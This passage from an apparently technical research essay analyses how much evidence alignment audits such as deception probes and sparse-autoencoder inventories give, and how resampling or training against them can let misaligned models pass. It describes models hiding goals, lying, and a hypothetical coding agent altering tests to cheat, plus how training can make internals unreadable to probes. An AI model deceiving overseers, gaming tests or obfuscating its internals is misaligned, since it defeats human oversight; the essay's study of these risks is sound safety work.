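In MacDermott's scenario, 18% of candidates pass, so a passing model represents −log₂ 0.18, or about 2.5, selection bits. A clean audit provides 3.2 evidence bits, the same as the earlier detector with the same error rates. Resampling doesn't reduce this evidence, so the odds that the model is aligned still rise by the full factor of nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. Subtracting the selection bits from the evidence bits would leave only 0.7 bits and put the chance of alignment at 15% instead of 50%.

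Training against the audit involves the same number of selection bits as resampling, because it also ends with a result that 18% of ordinary candidates would have matched. If the penalty turns every failing model into a typical passing model of the same kind, aligned or misaligned, the KL divergence is 3.0 bits for training and 2.5 for resampling. Despite this small difference, a clean audit provides 3.2 evidence bits after resampling and none after training.

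Resampling changes the distribution of models less than any other method that guarantees a pass, as measured by KL divergence. It removes the failing models and keeps the passing ones in the same proportions. Any other method that guarantees a pass changes those proportions, and the change can favour either aligned or misaligned models.

### The share of aligned candidates

On the budget view, a search through about ten candidates should exhaust an audit with a 10% false-pass rate. MacDermott's developer can search through any number and still have a 50% chance of an aligned model. The two results agree once one asks what share of the candidates is aligned. The budget example assumed that none were, whereas MacDermott assumes 10%. With the same audit, other shares give these results:

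| Share of candidates aligned | Average tries until a pass | Selection bits | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 0% | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0% |

In this table, heavier selection goes with worse models because both result from a shortage of aligned candidates, not because selection causes the harm. If no candidates are aligned, every pass is a false pass, and resampling only determines how long the developer waits for one.

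MacDermott accepts that resampling does little good if aligned models are very rare or the audit is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several audits with independent errors would help. Passing one audit as good as the one in his scenario raises the chance from 1% to 8%, passing two raises it to 45%, and passing three raises it to 88%.

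### When candidates share their causes

The developer in the scenario knows that 10% of the ideas work. In practice, nobody knows the share, and the candidates are not independent. A commenter on the reply to MacDermott's post pointed out that successive training runs may differ in only a few settings, and that the ideas all come from one research community, perhaps even from the same people. A commenter on MacDermott's own post expected the ideas to succeed or fail together, because many may work if alignment is easy and perhaps none will if it is hard. If so, each failed audit is evidence that the share is low, which makes the next candidate less likely to work.

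Suppose the share of aligned candidates is either 50% or 1%, and the developer considers these equally likely. The audit is the same as before. A model that passes on the first try has a 75% chance of being aligned, while one that passes after five failures has a 25% chance.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 57% |
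| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |

The audit is as strong after five failures as it was at the first try, because a pass still multiplies the odds that a candidate is aligned by nine. Before any audit, the chance that a candidate is aligned is 25.5%, the average of 50% and 1%. Five failures make the 50% share look very unlikely and reduce that chance to 3.6%. A pass then brings it back to 25%, almost where it started.

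An outsider who hears only that the model passed learns less from the audit. If the developer was always going to continue until a model passed, the announcement doesn't help the outsider determine the true share of aligned models. The passing model has a 90% chance of being aligned if that share is 50% and an 8% chance if it is 1%, which averages to 49%. For this outsider, the clean audit provides 1.5 bits of evidence instead of 3.2, a loss that the budget view correctly identifies.

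Candidates from an automated search can strongly resemble each other. When Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that reduce alignment failures, 98% of the methods for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) relied on the same basic technique. In another test, teams of five agents worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The experimenters sorted the methods into eight families and measured diversity as entropy, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all eight equally. Teams whose agents each started from a different human idea began at 1.9 bits but were near 0.4 in the second half of the search, about as diverse as an even choice among 1.3 families. A hundred candidates from such a search are much more like repeated tries of one idea than separate draws from a list.

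### Developers who learn from failures

Blind resampling is also wasteful, and developers don't do it. They try to find out why a model failed and change the next one accordingly. A reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether iterating against a detection technique differs in any important way from optimising against it. MacDermott grants that developers use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next and can overfit to them, but he thinks the process is much closer to random search than to gradient descent. As evidence he cites ordinary machine learning, where overfitting to validation data happens but is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

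Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a loop of this kind for aligning early human-level AI systems. Developers audit a model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel, including interpretability. When they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again with what they have learned. The essay acknowledges that each round applies "a bit of selection pressure" against the audits. According to the essay, developers with excellent versions of many different audits could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without meaningfully weakening them. If they had only two or three audits and were unlucky, a handful of rounds could produce a misaligned model that passes. The essay adds that any estimate also depends on how likely misalignment seemed to begin with, the same quantity that separates MacDermott's scenario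 from the budget example.

What developers learn from a failure can change either the share of aligned candidates or the false-pass rate. If MacDermott's developer finds a real cause and the fix doubles the share of aligned candidates to 20%, a passing model's chance of being aligned rises from 50% to 69%. If the fix instead removes only the sign of the fault, so that half of the misaligned models that would have failed now pass, the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 55% and a passing model's chance of being aligned falls from 50% to 15%. More models pass in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from a rising pass rate which kind of fix it was.

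*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that the loop tends towards the bad case. Developers deploy a model, detect failures, add them to the evaluations and reward models, and retrain. Retraining removes only the failures they detected, and every patch gives the model another cue to when good behaviour is required. The paper concludes that this process never separates real compliance from well-hidden conditional compliance. That is true of a model whose hidden fault no available audit can detect, but it is too strong as a claim about selection in general. If misaligned models fail an audit more often than aligned ones, the audit separates them to some degree, provided that developers use it to discard models and keep it out of the reward.

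Anthropic's automated researchers directly test steered selection, though on behavioural benchmarks instead of interpretability audits. Three teams of agents each searched for training methods that made a model resist jailbreaks, and each saw its scores on a different benchmark. A monitor blocked any method that trained on benchmark data, so the benchmark could influence a model only through the agents' choice of what to try next. Together the teams trained and scored 453 methods, about 150 each, and picking the best of 150 is roughly 7 bits of selection. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, and in two of them the typical agent's best method closed more than two thirds of the gap to a perfect score. On average, a team's winning method made almost no difference on the measures that the team had not been scored on.

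That result weakens MacDermott's case for validation. Nobody trained against the benchmark, yet the search still produced methods that worked for that benchmark and little else. However, the agents knew which benchmark counted, and they had only one. When agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten alignment failures in the study.

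Even then, the later stages of the search may have added little. For deception, the researchers ran a separate behavioural audit on four methods from different points in the ranking, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Results were similar for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show that the gains stop, but choosing the winner over a middling method clearly improved the audit results much less than one would expect from its benchmark score.

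### When training on the audit could win

The reply to MacDermott rejects the idea that keeping an audit out of training is always better, and equally the idea that training on it is always better. It writes Bayes' rule with the training method as an explicit condition. With "odds" meaning the probability of being aligned divided by the probability of being misaligned, the formula is

odds(aligned | pass, method) = [P(pass | aligned, method) / P(pass | misaligned, method)] × odds(aligned | method).

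The ratio in brackets is the strength of the audit, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of evidence bits. The last term is the base rate, the odds that the method produces an aligned model. Both can change when the developer changes the method. Training on an audit usually makes the audit weaker, but it may also make aligned models more common. Training on the audit is the better choice if it raises the base rate, in bits of odds, by more than it reduces the evidence bits.

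In MacDermott's scenario, resampling multiplies the initial 1:9 odds of alignment by nine, giving even odds. If training makes the audit useless, it must raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match that result. A smaller increase is enough if the audit still provides some evidence. Suppose that after training all aligned models pass and half of the misaligned ones do, so a pass provides 1 bit of evidence. Training then beats resampling if it raises the share of aligned models above a third. At 40%, a passing model has a 57% chance of being aligned.

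The reply gives a reason to think that gains of this size are possible. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a good result, so pressure to pass the audit may shape its values instead. If those values persist as the model becomes more capable, the early pressure has done lasting good, even though the finished model could easily fool the audit. The reply uses the crudest possible test as an example, asking the model whether it is aligned. Any capable model can answer yes late in training, but asking the same question early might help steer the model towards honesty. The argument depends on values forming early and lasting, which the reply suggests is possible but does not demonstrate.

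Training on a bad proxy can also make a good score evidence of misalignment, which is worse than making the proxy useless. The reply gives the example of a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small faults would admit to them and fail, while a deceptive model would admit nothing and pass. If all misaligned models passed and only half of the aligned ones did, passing would be 1 bit of evidence against the model, and the developer would do better to keep the first model without testing it.

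Cost also matters. Resampling in MacDermott's scenario takes 5.6 training runs on average, and the reply considers runs that cost $10 billion each. A developer who can afford only three runs has a 45% chance of getting a model that passes. Training against the audit produces a pass every time, so it tempts a developer with a small budget, whether or not the pass is informative.

The reply recommends using good audits on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to abandon. This can provide far more evidence than stopping at the first model that passes. Suppose each idea on MacDermott's list always produces aligned models or always produces misaligned ones. If a developer trains three models with the same idea and all three pass, the chance that the idea is good rises from 10% to about 99%. This calculation assumes that the audit's errors are independent from one model to the next, which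 is doubtful for models trained in the same way.

To apply the formula, a developer must know how often misaligned models pass an audit after being trained against it, and that audit cannot measure this. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends using some of the available signals in training and keeping others for evaluation. Suppose MacDermott's developer has two audits of equal quality with independent errors. If the developer keeps both out of training and resamples until a model passes both, that model has a 90% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against one and it becomes useless, passing the other still raises the chance from 10% to 50%. To get back to 90%, training would have to raise the share of aligned models to 50% before the remaining audit is applied. The calculation assumes that training against one audit leaves the other's error rates unchanged,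 which is doubtful if both read the same internal representations.

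## The view that the tie between reading and behaviour matters most

Training ruins the audit in MacDermott's scenario because a very small change to the weights is assumed to let a misaligned model pass. On another view, the main question is whether that assumption holds, which depends on how much a model would lose if the audited reading changed while its behaviour stayed the same. If it would lose little, training against the audit will probably change the reading and leave the fault, but if it would lose a lot, removing the fault may be easier than changing only the reading.

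On this view, the harm from training against an audit depends on how strong the training pressure is and how far the model can hide the relevant features without damaging its own thinking. Suppose a model has learned to avoid being shut down because it cannot pursue its other goals once it is off. A probe that reads a weighted sum of sparse features would probably stop working if the model were trained against it, because the model can reason about shutdown without those particular features. A tool that reads the structure the reasoning depends on might keep working, especially if developers use it early in training, but such a tool is still hypothetical.

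### The cost of separation

A simple comparison of losses makes the argument more exact. Suppose a model has the fault and fails the audit, and developers add a penalty P for failing. The model can stay as it is and incur P. It can keep the fault but lose the sign that the audit detects, which incurs S, the loss from separating the two. Or it can lose the fault, and with it B, the reward that the faulty behaviour was earning. If training finds the option with the smallest loss, the fault disappears only when B is smaller than both P and S.

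*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) makes a similar comparison in words. Gradient descent generally learns whatever is easiest to learn, so breaking an intervention only has to be harder than learning the behaviour the developer wants. If the model can do well on the task only by misbehaving, B is very large, and the intervention has to withstand almost any pressure.

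A hypothetical coding agent sometimes cheats by altering the tests instead of fixing the program, and would lose 3 units of reward if it stopped. One audit reads the agent's internal estimate of which tests it can alter, which it needs in order to cheat. Changing that reading while still cheating would lower the agent's reward by 10 units. Another audit reads a feature for guilt, which usually accompanies the cheating but doesn't contribute to it, and changing that reading would lower the reward by 0.1 units.

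| Penalty for failing | Audit of the needed quantity | Audit of the by-product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| 1 | Nothing changes | The sign goes, the fault stays |
| 5 | The fault goes | The sign goes, the fault stays |

If both audits have the error rates from MacDermott's scenario, where 10% of candidates are aligned, a developer who resamples gets 3.2 evidence bits from either audit and ends up with a model that has a 50% chance of being aligned. The results differ when the developer instead trains against the audits with a penalty of 5 units. Of 1,000 models, 810 are misaligned and fail. Training against the needed quantity removes the fault from all 810, so 910 of the 1,000 are aligned, while training against the by-product removes only the sign of the fault and leaves 100 aligned.

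A bit count does not capture this difference, because the figures for both audits are the same as in MacDermott's scenario, 2.5 selection bits and a KL divergence of 3.0 bits. The developer cannot see the difference in the audit results either, because all 1,000 models pass either way and a pass no longer provides any evidence. The 91% comes entirely from a higher base rate. To know that it has risen, the developer needs some other reason to believe that B is smaller than S.

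### What the model needs and what the tool reads

The penalty for separation, S, is easy to overestimate. A reader of *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggested that the brain's reading of other people's feelings is robust because an accurate model of those feelings is useful for many other things. Byrnes replied that this usefulness would keep the model accurate but would not keep it visible to the tool. Similarly, the coding agent must represent which tests it can alter, but it may not have to do so in the form the audit reads. S is only the penalty for representing this information differently, which may be far smaller than the penalty for lacking it.

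Auditors could disable the internal direction they are reading and measure how much worse the model performs. This quick test can therefore mislead, because it shows only how much the model relies on that direction now, and the model has time to adapt during training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example in which the data teaches a concept and developers remove one direction for that concept from every update. The model eventually learns another way to express it.

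Byrnes proposes a design, based loosely on the human brain, that would protect the reading. One part holds beliefs and learns by predicting what will happen, while another holds desires and scores each thought or plan. The audit reads the beliefs and influences the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, so no gradient directly pushes the beliefs to become harder to read. Byrnes later added that this protection is incomplete, because if the system happens to have a plan the audit misses, the reward will make it choose that plan more often. Language models also lack this division between beliefs and desires, and it is unclear whether developers could create one without making the models less capable.

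The design is the most favourable of four arrangements ranked in the discussion of *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like “training on interp”* (2026). The table lists them from least to most favourable.

| Arrangement | How training can change the reading |
|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the probe | Directly, by adjusting the activations |
| The probe score is part of the reward | By making high-scoring answers more common, with possible side effects on the activations |
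| The same, but the probe reads a frozen copy of the model | Only by changing the text |
| The probe reads beliefs, and the reward updates only desires | Only indirectly |

The top two rows differ for a mathematical reason. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, never send gradients through the reward. These methods make some answers more likely than others, but they do not directly teach the model to produce the same answer with different activations.

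### Richer feedback

Goodfire wants to use readings of a model's internals to guide its training, which it calls intentional design. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, begins by arguing that ordinary feedback conveys little information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit. An expert's written comment can explain which part of an answer was wrong and why, but conventional training discards most of that information.

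To use such comments, developers have to connect words to parts of the model. McGrath's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire breaks the gradient from one text into parts by comparing it with the directions of sparse features. At each position in the text, it takes the inner product of the gradient and each feature's direction, then multiplies it by how active the feature is. The inner product is larger the more closely the two align. The average over the text estimates how much training would affect that feature.

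The result is a list of labelled changes, so a person could keep the arithmetic change and drop the pirate one. McGrath imagines a language model making these choices for every training example, guided by a written constitution. Keep-or-drop choices on a list of 20 entries can convey up to 20 bits about a single text, compared with 1 bit for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The useful amount is smaller if some labels are wrong or some features overlap.

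On the budget view, these extra bits put more pressure on the features. Goodfire sees them as a way to avoid harm, because ordinary feedback also reinforces whatever else the text contains. In the pirate example, the affected features include encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

Deleting an entry from the gradient isn't enough to drop it, because the data still rewards pirate speech and training will find another route to it. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop" (the procedure that computes gradients), which means developers should change what training favours instead of trying to block it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview with McGrath and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, McGrath gives the example of inoculation prompting. If flawed exercises reward a model for cheating while its instructions forbid it,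 the model also learns to ignore instructions. Permitting cheating in the instructions lets the model cheat in the exercises without becoming less obedient in general. Methods like this make the wanted lesson easier to learn, so the reading is under less pressure.

### Probes and reward models

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that critics hold internal readings to a stricter standard than other training signals. All training optimizes some proxy for what developers want. Critics accept this when the proxy is the model's behaviour, and according to the post, there is no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Internals may even be the better proxy for some goals, because behaviour alone may not show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it detected someone watching.

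A commenter on the post adds that developers have already trained models on something very like a probe. A reward model is typically a language model with a final step that computes a single score as a weighted sum of its last activations. A linear probe does the same, usually at an earlier layer. According to the commenter, this training did not do anything very bad to interpretability.

This precedent supports some uses of probes more than others. A reward model is usually a separate network that scores the finished text, so the model in training can change its score only by writing something different. That resembles a probe on a frozen copy, but it provides little evidence about a probe on the model in training. Reward models are also not robust to heavy optimization.

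The greater concern in the post is probes that developers keep refitting during training, for example every 100 steps. After training against a fixed probe, developers can probably fit a new one that works, but repeated refitting pressures the model to become unreadable to every probe of that type. One commenter objected that a model that has shifted its representations once and remained readable will probably do the same again. The reply was that many rounds of refitting apply much more pressure than one.

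### Where the pressure goes

A reply to the question post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing among labelled parts of a gradient would avoid the problem only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part. Since they cannot, the reply argues, the selection pressure moves into the parts they do not know about or do not fully understand. How much this matters depends partly on how completely a model's mechanisms can be explained.

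Another critic argues that internals are different from behaviour because developers need a detector they have kept out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but if they train on internals and the bad sign disappears, they have nothing left to check. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that interpretability includes many techniques. If a linear probe stops working, a nonlinear one might still work, and so might an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

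Goodfire suggests dividing the tools in a similar way, with fast ones for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they may fail together. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review, adds that correlated failures are hard to measure, because two tools can share blind spots or degrade together under training.

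Defenders also deny that most of the pressure goes into hidden parts. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* points out that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the model already shows. Suppose a model writes 32 answers and cheats in half of them, and a probe misses 10% of the cheating answers and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. On average, 14.4 honest answers and 1.6 cheating answers escape the penalty, so nine tenths of the answers training reinforces are honest.

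That head start may not last. If missed cheats earn slightly more reward than honest answers, so that each round of training raises their ratio to honest answers by 10%, they catch up after 23 rounds. With error rates of 1% instead of 10%, they catch up after 48. If they earn less than honest answers, they die out. A more accurate probe therefore delays missed cheats, but whether they eventually overtake honest answers depends on how S compares with B.

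Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, in which it rewarded a model using probes on a frozen copy and found that the probes still worked afterwards. McGrath suggests that the model's behaviour was easier to change than its representations in this case, but he does not claim that this holds in general. The case also seems favourable, because a model can often avoid a false statement with little loss of reward by saying that it does not know. Deception that earns a large reward would be harder to give up.

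Goodfire's recommendations are cautious. In the interview, Balsam advises against using these techniques to make a model less deceptive given current understanding, and McGrath says developers should not yet use them on frontier models. In a discussion thread, *themanxloiner's shortform*, McGrath says he would endorse them for a frontier training run only with a strong solution for keeping training and testing separate. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the research is worth pursuing than about what developers should do now.

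### What the view predicts

The view predicts that the same audit can survive in one task and fail in another under equal pressure, depending on how easily the model can find an honest way to do well. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* offers this as a likely explanation for conflicting experimental results. Probes held up where honest answers were easy to find but failed where the reward required the behaviour the probes detected.

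This view also predicts that a stronger penalty can sometimes help. In the coding example, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 units does not change the by-product, but with the other audit it removes the fault. On the budget view, a stronger penalty only uses up the audit faster.

A reading can also stop tracking behaviour even when the developer has applied zero bits of selection to it. Ordinary training for some other purpose may change a by-product that the model does not need, which would weaken an audit that relies on it. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this drift in models they trained without any probe penalty.

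The main weakness of the view is that it can explain any result afterwards. Its proponents can say that the reading was hard to separate from the behaviour if a probe survives, and easy to separate if it fails. To make a prediction, developers would have to estimate S and B beforehand, perhaps by training small throwaway models with a known fault under penalties of different strengths. Those estimates might not carry over to a more capable model, which may have more ways to represent the same knowledge. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concedes a similar limit, that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that is actively working to subvert the probe.

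## How many bits a probe score and a sparse feature inventory carry

An audit's output bits, evidence bits and stored information are easy to confuse. Stored information is what the audit tool encodes about the fault it is meant to detect. A very long report can provide almost no evidence, and a one-word verdict can depend on thousands of bits of stored information.

### How a probe turns labels into a score

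In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. They made most of the transcripts by taking an existing conversation and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with the answer "Yes" or "No". The answer counts as a falsehood if it is "No" after an honest conversation or "Yes" after a deceptive one.

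The simplest probe reads the activations h at one layer and one position in the text, and computes the score

s = w·h / κ + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, κ is a fixed scaling constant, and b is an offset. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of ln(1 + e^(−ys)) over the labelled transcripts, where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. This loss is near zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, when the score is zero.

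Hollinsworth and colleagues fit one such probe at each of six layers and average the results. They often add a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and score the transcript once with each answer filled in. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both. They set the threshold so that only a small share of honest text, such as 1% or 2%, scores above it, and they count anything below it as clean.

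### What the score holds and what the probe holds

A computer may store the probe score as a 16-bit number, but most of those bits are noise. If rewording the question typically shifts the score by a tenth of its range, only about ten levels are distinguishable, which is 3.3 output bits. Applying the threshold reduces this to 1 output bit.

The loss on transcripts kept out of training shows how informative the score is about a single transcript. Half of these transcripts contained a falsehood, so giving each a 50% probability of containing one would result in a loss of 1 bit per transcript. The linear probes had an average loss of 0.49 bits, so their scores supplied at least 0.51 bits about the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a larger "axial" probe, a small transformer that takes input from all six layers at every token of the last exchange. Its loss was 0.07 bits, so it supplied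 at least 0.93 bits. They trained both kinds of probe on the same 152,980 labels, but the axial probe has 7.3 million parameters to the linear probes' 24,582 and uses far more of the activations.

The number of labels limits how much a probe can learn from them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts and a fixed training procedure, and only the yes-or-no labels can vary. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the texts, so training can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different probes, and the resulting probe holds at most 1,000 bits from the labels. A score with ten distinguishable levels carries at most about 3.3 bits, so the probe behind it can hold about 300 times as much information as the score does.

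Some of the stored bits may have nothing to do with the fault. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit any labelling of 1,000 texts, even a random one. A probe fitted to random labels would hold all 1,000 bits and be useless on new text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes cannot memorise their labels this way, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can divide 152,980 points in only about 2²⁷⁰⁰⁰ ways. A linear probe at one layer can therefore hold at most about 27,000 bits from the labels, so to do well it has to find a pattern that many transcripts share.

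Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, which also reduces the information in each label from 1 bit to about 0.94 bits. If the same conversation appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", the two labels are always opposite, so the second adds no information.

A good probe may need much less information than its labels could supply, because the language model has already computed most of what the probe detects. If the activations contained a million candidate directions and one of them tracked falsehood, 20 bits would be enough to pick it out.

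### From error rates to a false-pass budget

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the axial probe on a model they had trained to have a hidden goal. When the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model responds to questions about computer chips by steering the user towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so when asked. If the prompt identifies a free-tier user, the model behaves as it did before this training.

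With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 2% of honest ones. A clean result is therefore about 16 times more likely (0.98/0.06) for an honest denial than for a false one, which is 4.0 bits of evidence. Because the probe misses 6% of false denials, the selection budget is −log₂ 0.06, or 4.1 bits. That corresponds to searching through about 17 candidates if their errors are independent.

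With free-tier users, the same probe caught only 2% of the denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. A clean result here provides no evidence, and the budget is 0.03 bits. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial is not a lie. An auditor who tested only the free tier would pass a model that promotes Bird Labs to every enterprise customer.

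These error rates describe answers from one model, but a developer who retrains is choosing among models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false denial scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 50% is guessing. AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five models, 83% and 81% for two others, and 63% for the last. Even if the probe had caught all eight, the false-pass rate among models could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, which gives a budget of only 1.7 bits.

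A probe with a high AUROC can also have a very small budget. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) used a linear probe to look for false claims in agents' reports on everyday tasks, such as returning an online purchase. The probe's AUROC was 97.9%, but how many of the 37 deceptive runs it caught depended heavily on the threshold. The paper counts catches per run and false alarms per turn. To make these comparable, the table assumes that each run has 16 turns, the benchmark's average, and that false alarms on different turns are independent.

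| False alarms per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs that pass | Evidence bits in a clean run | False-pass budget in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 85% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 72% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 44% | at least 2.5 | at least 3.7 |

The last row gives lower limits at 95% confidence, because 37 catches out of 37 do not establish that the false-pass rate is zero. The loosest threshold provides the most evidence, but under these assumptions it also rejects more than half of the honest runs. Zhang and colleagues replayed runs by Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations as it processed the text, not the agents' own. Such a probe can detect that a report contradicts earlier tool output, but not a belief that left no trace in the text.

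An average error rate can also hide a probe's near-total failure to detect one kind of deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely recognised spontaneous ones. In the smaller of its two models, only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers were spontaneous. Suppose a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate missed 1% of the instructed lies and 98% of the spontaneous ones. Its false-pass rate on this mixture would be about 10%, so a clean result would appear to provide 3.3 evidence bits, but it would provide none against spontaneous lies, the kind an auditor is likely to care about.

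*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that developers should match probes to particular kinds of deception. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 3.2 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 10.8. But choosing the best of 2,000 probes applies up to 11 bits of selection to the probes, so some of the 10.8-point gain may be luck. The results on synthetic data were more reassuring, because targeted probes often did better even when the experimenters chose them in advance.

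### How a sparse autoencoder produces an inventory

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix to get one number for each feature in the dictionary, then sets all but the largest few to zero. The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction and adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its number. Training adjusts both parts until the sum is close to the original activations. Some designs penalize the features' total activation instead of fixing how many are active.

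Training an autoencoder requires no labels, so its features have no names at first. Researchers or a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a short description of it.

Suppose the inventory for one token lists 64 active features out of 65,536. Each feature's position in the dictionary takes 16 bits to write down, so 64 positions take 1,024 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 296 bits (log₂ 64!) and leaves about 728 bits per token. Recording each feature's strength on a 16-level scale adds 4 bits per feature, for a total of about 984 bits. By comparison, 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each take 65,536 bits.

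The 728 bits are a maximum, because some features are much more common than others and many tend to occur together. Much of the list is also predictable. With a vocabulary of 131,072, each new token adds at most 17 bits to the text, and anyone with the text and the model's weights could compute the whole inventory without running an audit. The inventory is useful because it puts the model's internal state into a form that people can read.

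### From hundreds of bits to a verdict

Nobody can judge 65,536 features on every token, so auditors might make a checklist of 20 suspect features and record whether each one appears during the audit. The completed checklist has at most 20 output bits. If each feature appears in 1% of models, independently of the others, the checklist averages only 1.6 bits of information, because all 20 answers are usually no. A final pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit.

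An autoencoder for 4,096 activations and 65,536 features has about 537 million weights, but none of them were learned from labels about the fault. Auditors supply the knowledge of the fault when they describe the features and decide which to list. Picking 20 features out of 65,536 takes 259 bits, so even a one-word verdict depends on a fairly large set of choices. If the auditors list the wrong features, the verdict is worthless, even if the autoencoder is good.

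The number of evidence bits depends only on the error rates. Suppose a checklist has 20 features, 90% of misaligned models activate at least one of them, and each feature has a 0.5% chance of activating in an aligned model. An aligned model then passes all 20 checks 90% of the time, and a clean result provides about 3.2 evidence bits in favor of alignment. A probe with the same error rates would provide the same evidence with a single score.

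A longer checklist can make a clean result weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose a list of 200 features catches 95% of misaligned models, but only 37% of aligned models pass. The false-pass budget rises from 3.3 to 4.3 bits, while the evidence in a clean result falls from 3.2 to 2.9 bits. The developer would also have to discard almost two thirds of the aligned models.

### Description length and what the inventory leaves out

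One way to judge an autoencoder is by how well it compresses the activations. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best account of the data is the one that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits, counting the bits for the account itself. For an autoencoder, the message consists of the active features, their strengths, a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and the dictionary. The dictionary is sent only once, so it adds fewer bits per token as the amount of data grows.

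This criterion guards against dictionaries that only look simple. A dictionary of 1,048,576 features might be sparser, needing 56 active features per token instead of 64, but each feature takes more bits to specify, so the list takes 871 bits instead of 728. In the extreme case, a dictionary could contain one feature for every set of activations in the data. Each token would need only one active feature and no correction, but the dictionary would be as long as the data and would explain nothing.

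The correction can make up most of the message. Suppose the 4,096 activations are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and the receiver needs to know them with an error of 1% of that variance. Sending them directly takes 4,096 × ½ log₂ 100, or about 13,600 bits. If the inventory accounts for 90% of the variance, the correction takes 4,096 × ½ log₂ 10, or about 6,800 bits. Adding the 984 bits for features and strengths brings the total to about 7,800. This is 43% shorter than sending the activations directly, but the correction still makes up 87% of it.

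Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so their corrections would be shorter than this. Much of the correction may also be noise that doesn't affect the output. But auditors cannot assume that all of it is harmless, because training favours features that account for a lot of variance. A signal that accounts for 0.01% of the variance could determine whether the model deceives a user, and leaving it out would hardly affect the reconstruction error. A clean inventory is therefore evidence only about faults the dictionary can represent.

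### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault they knew nothing about. A red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones it read about in a prompt. This showed that it had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. The red team also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

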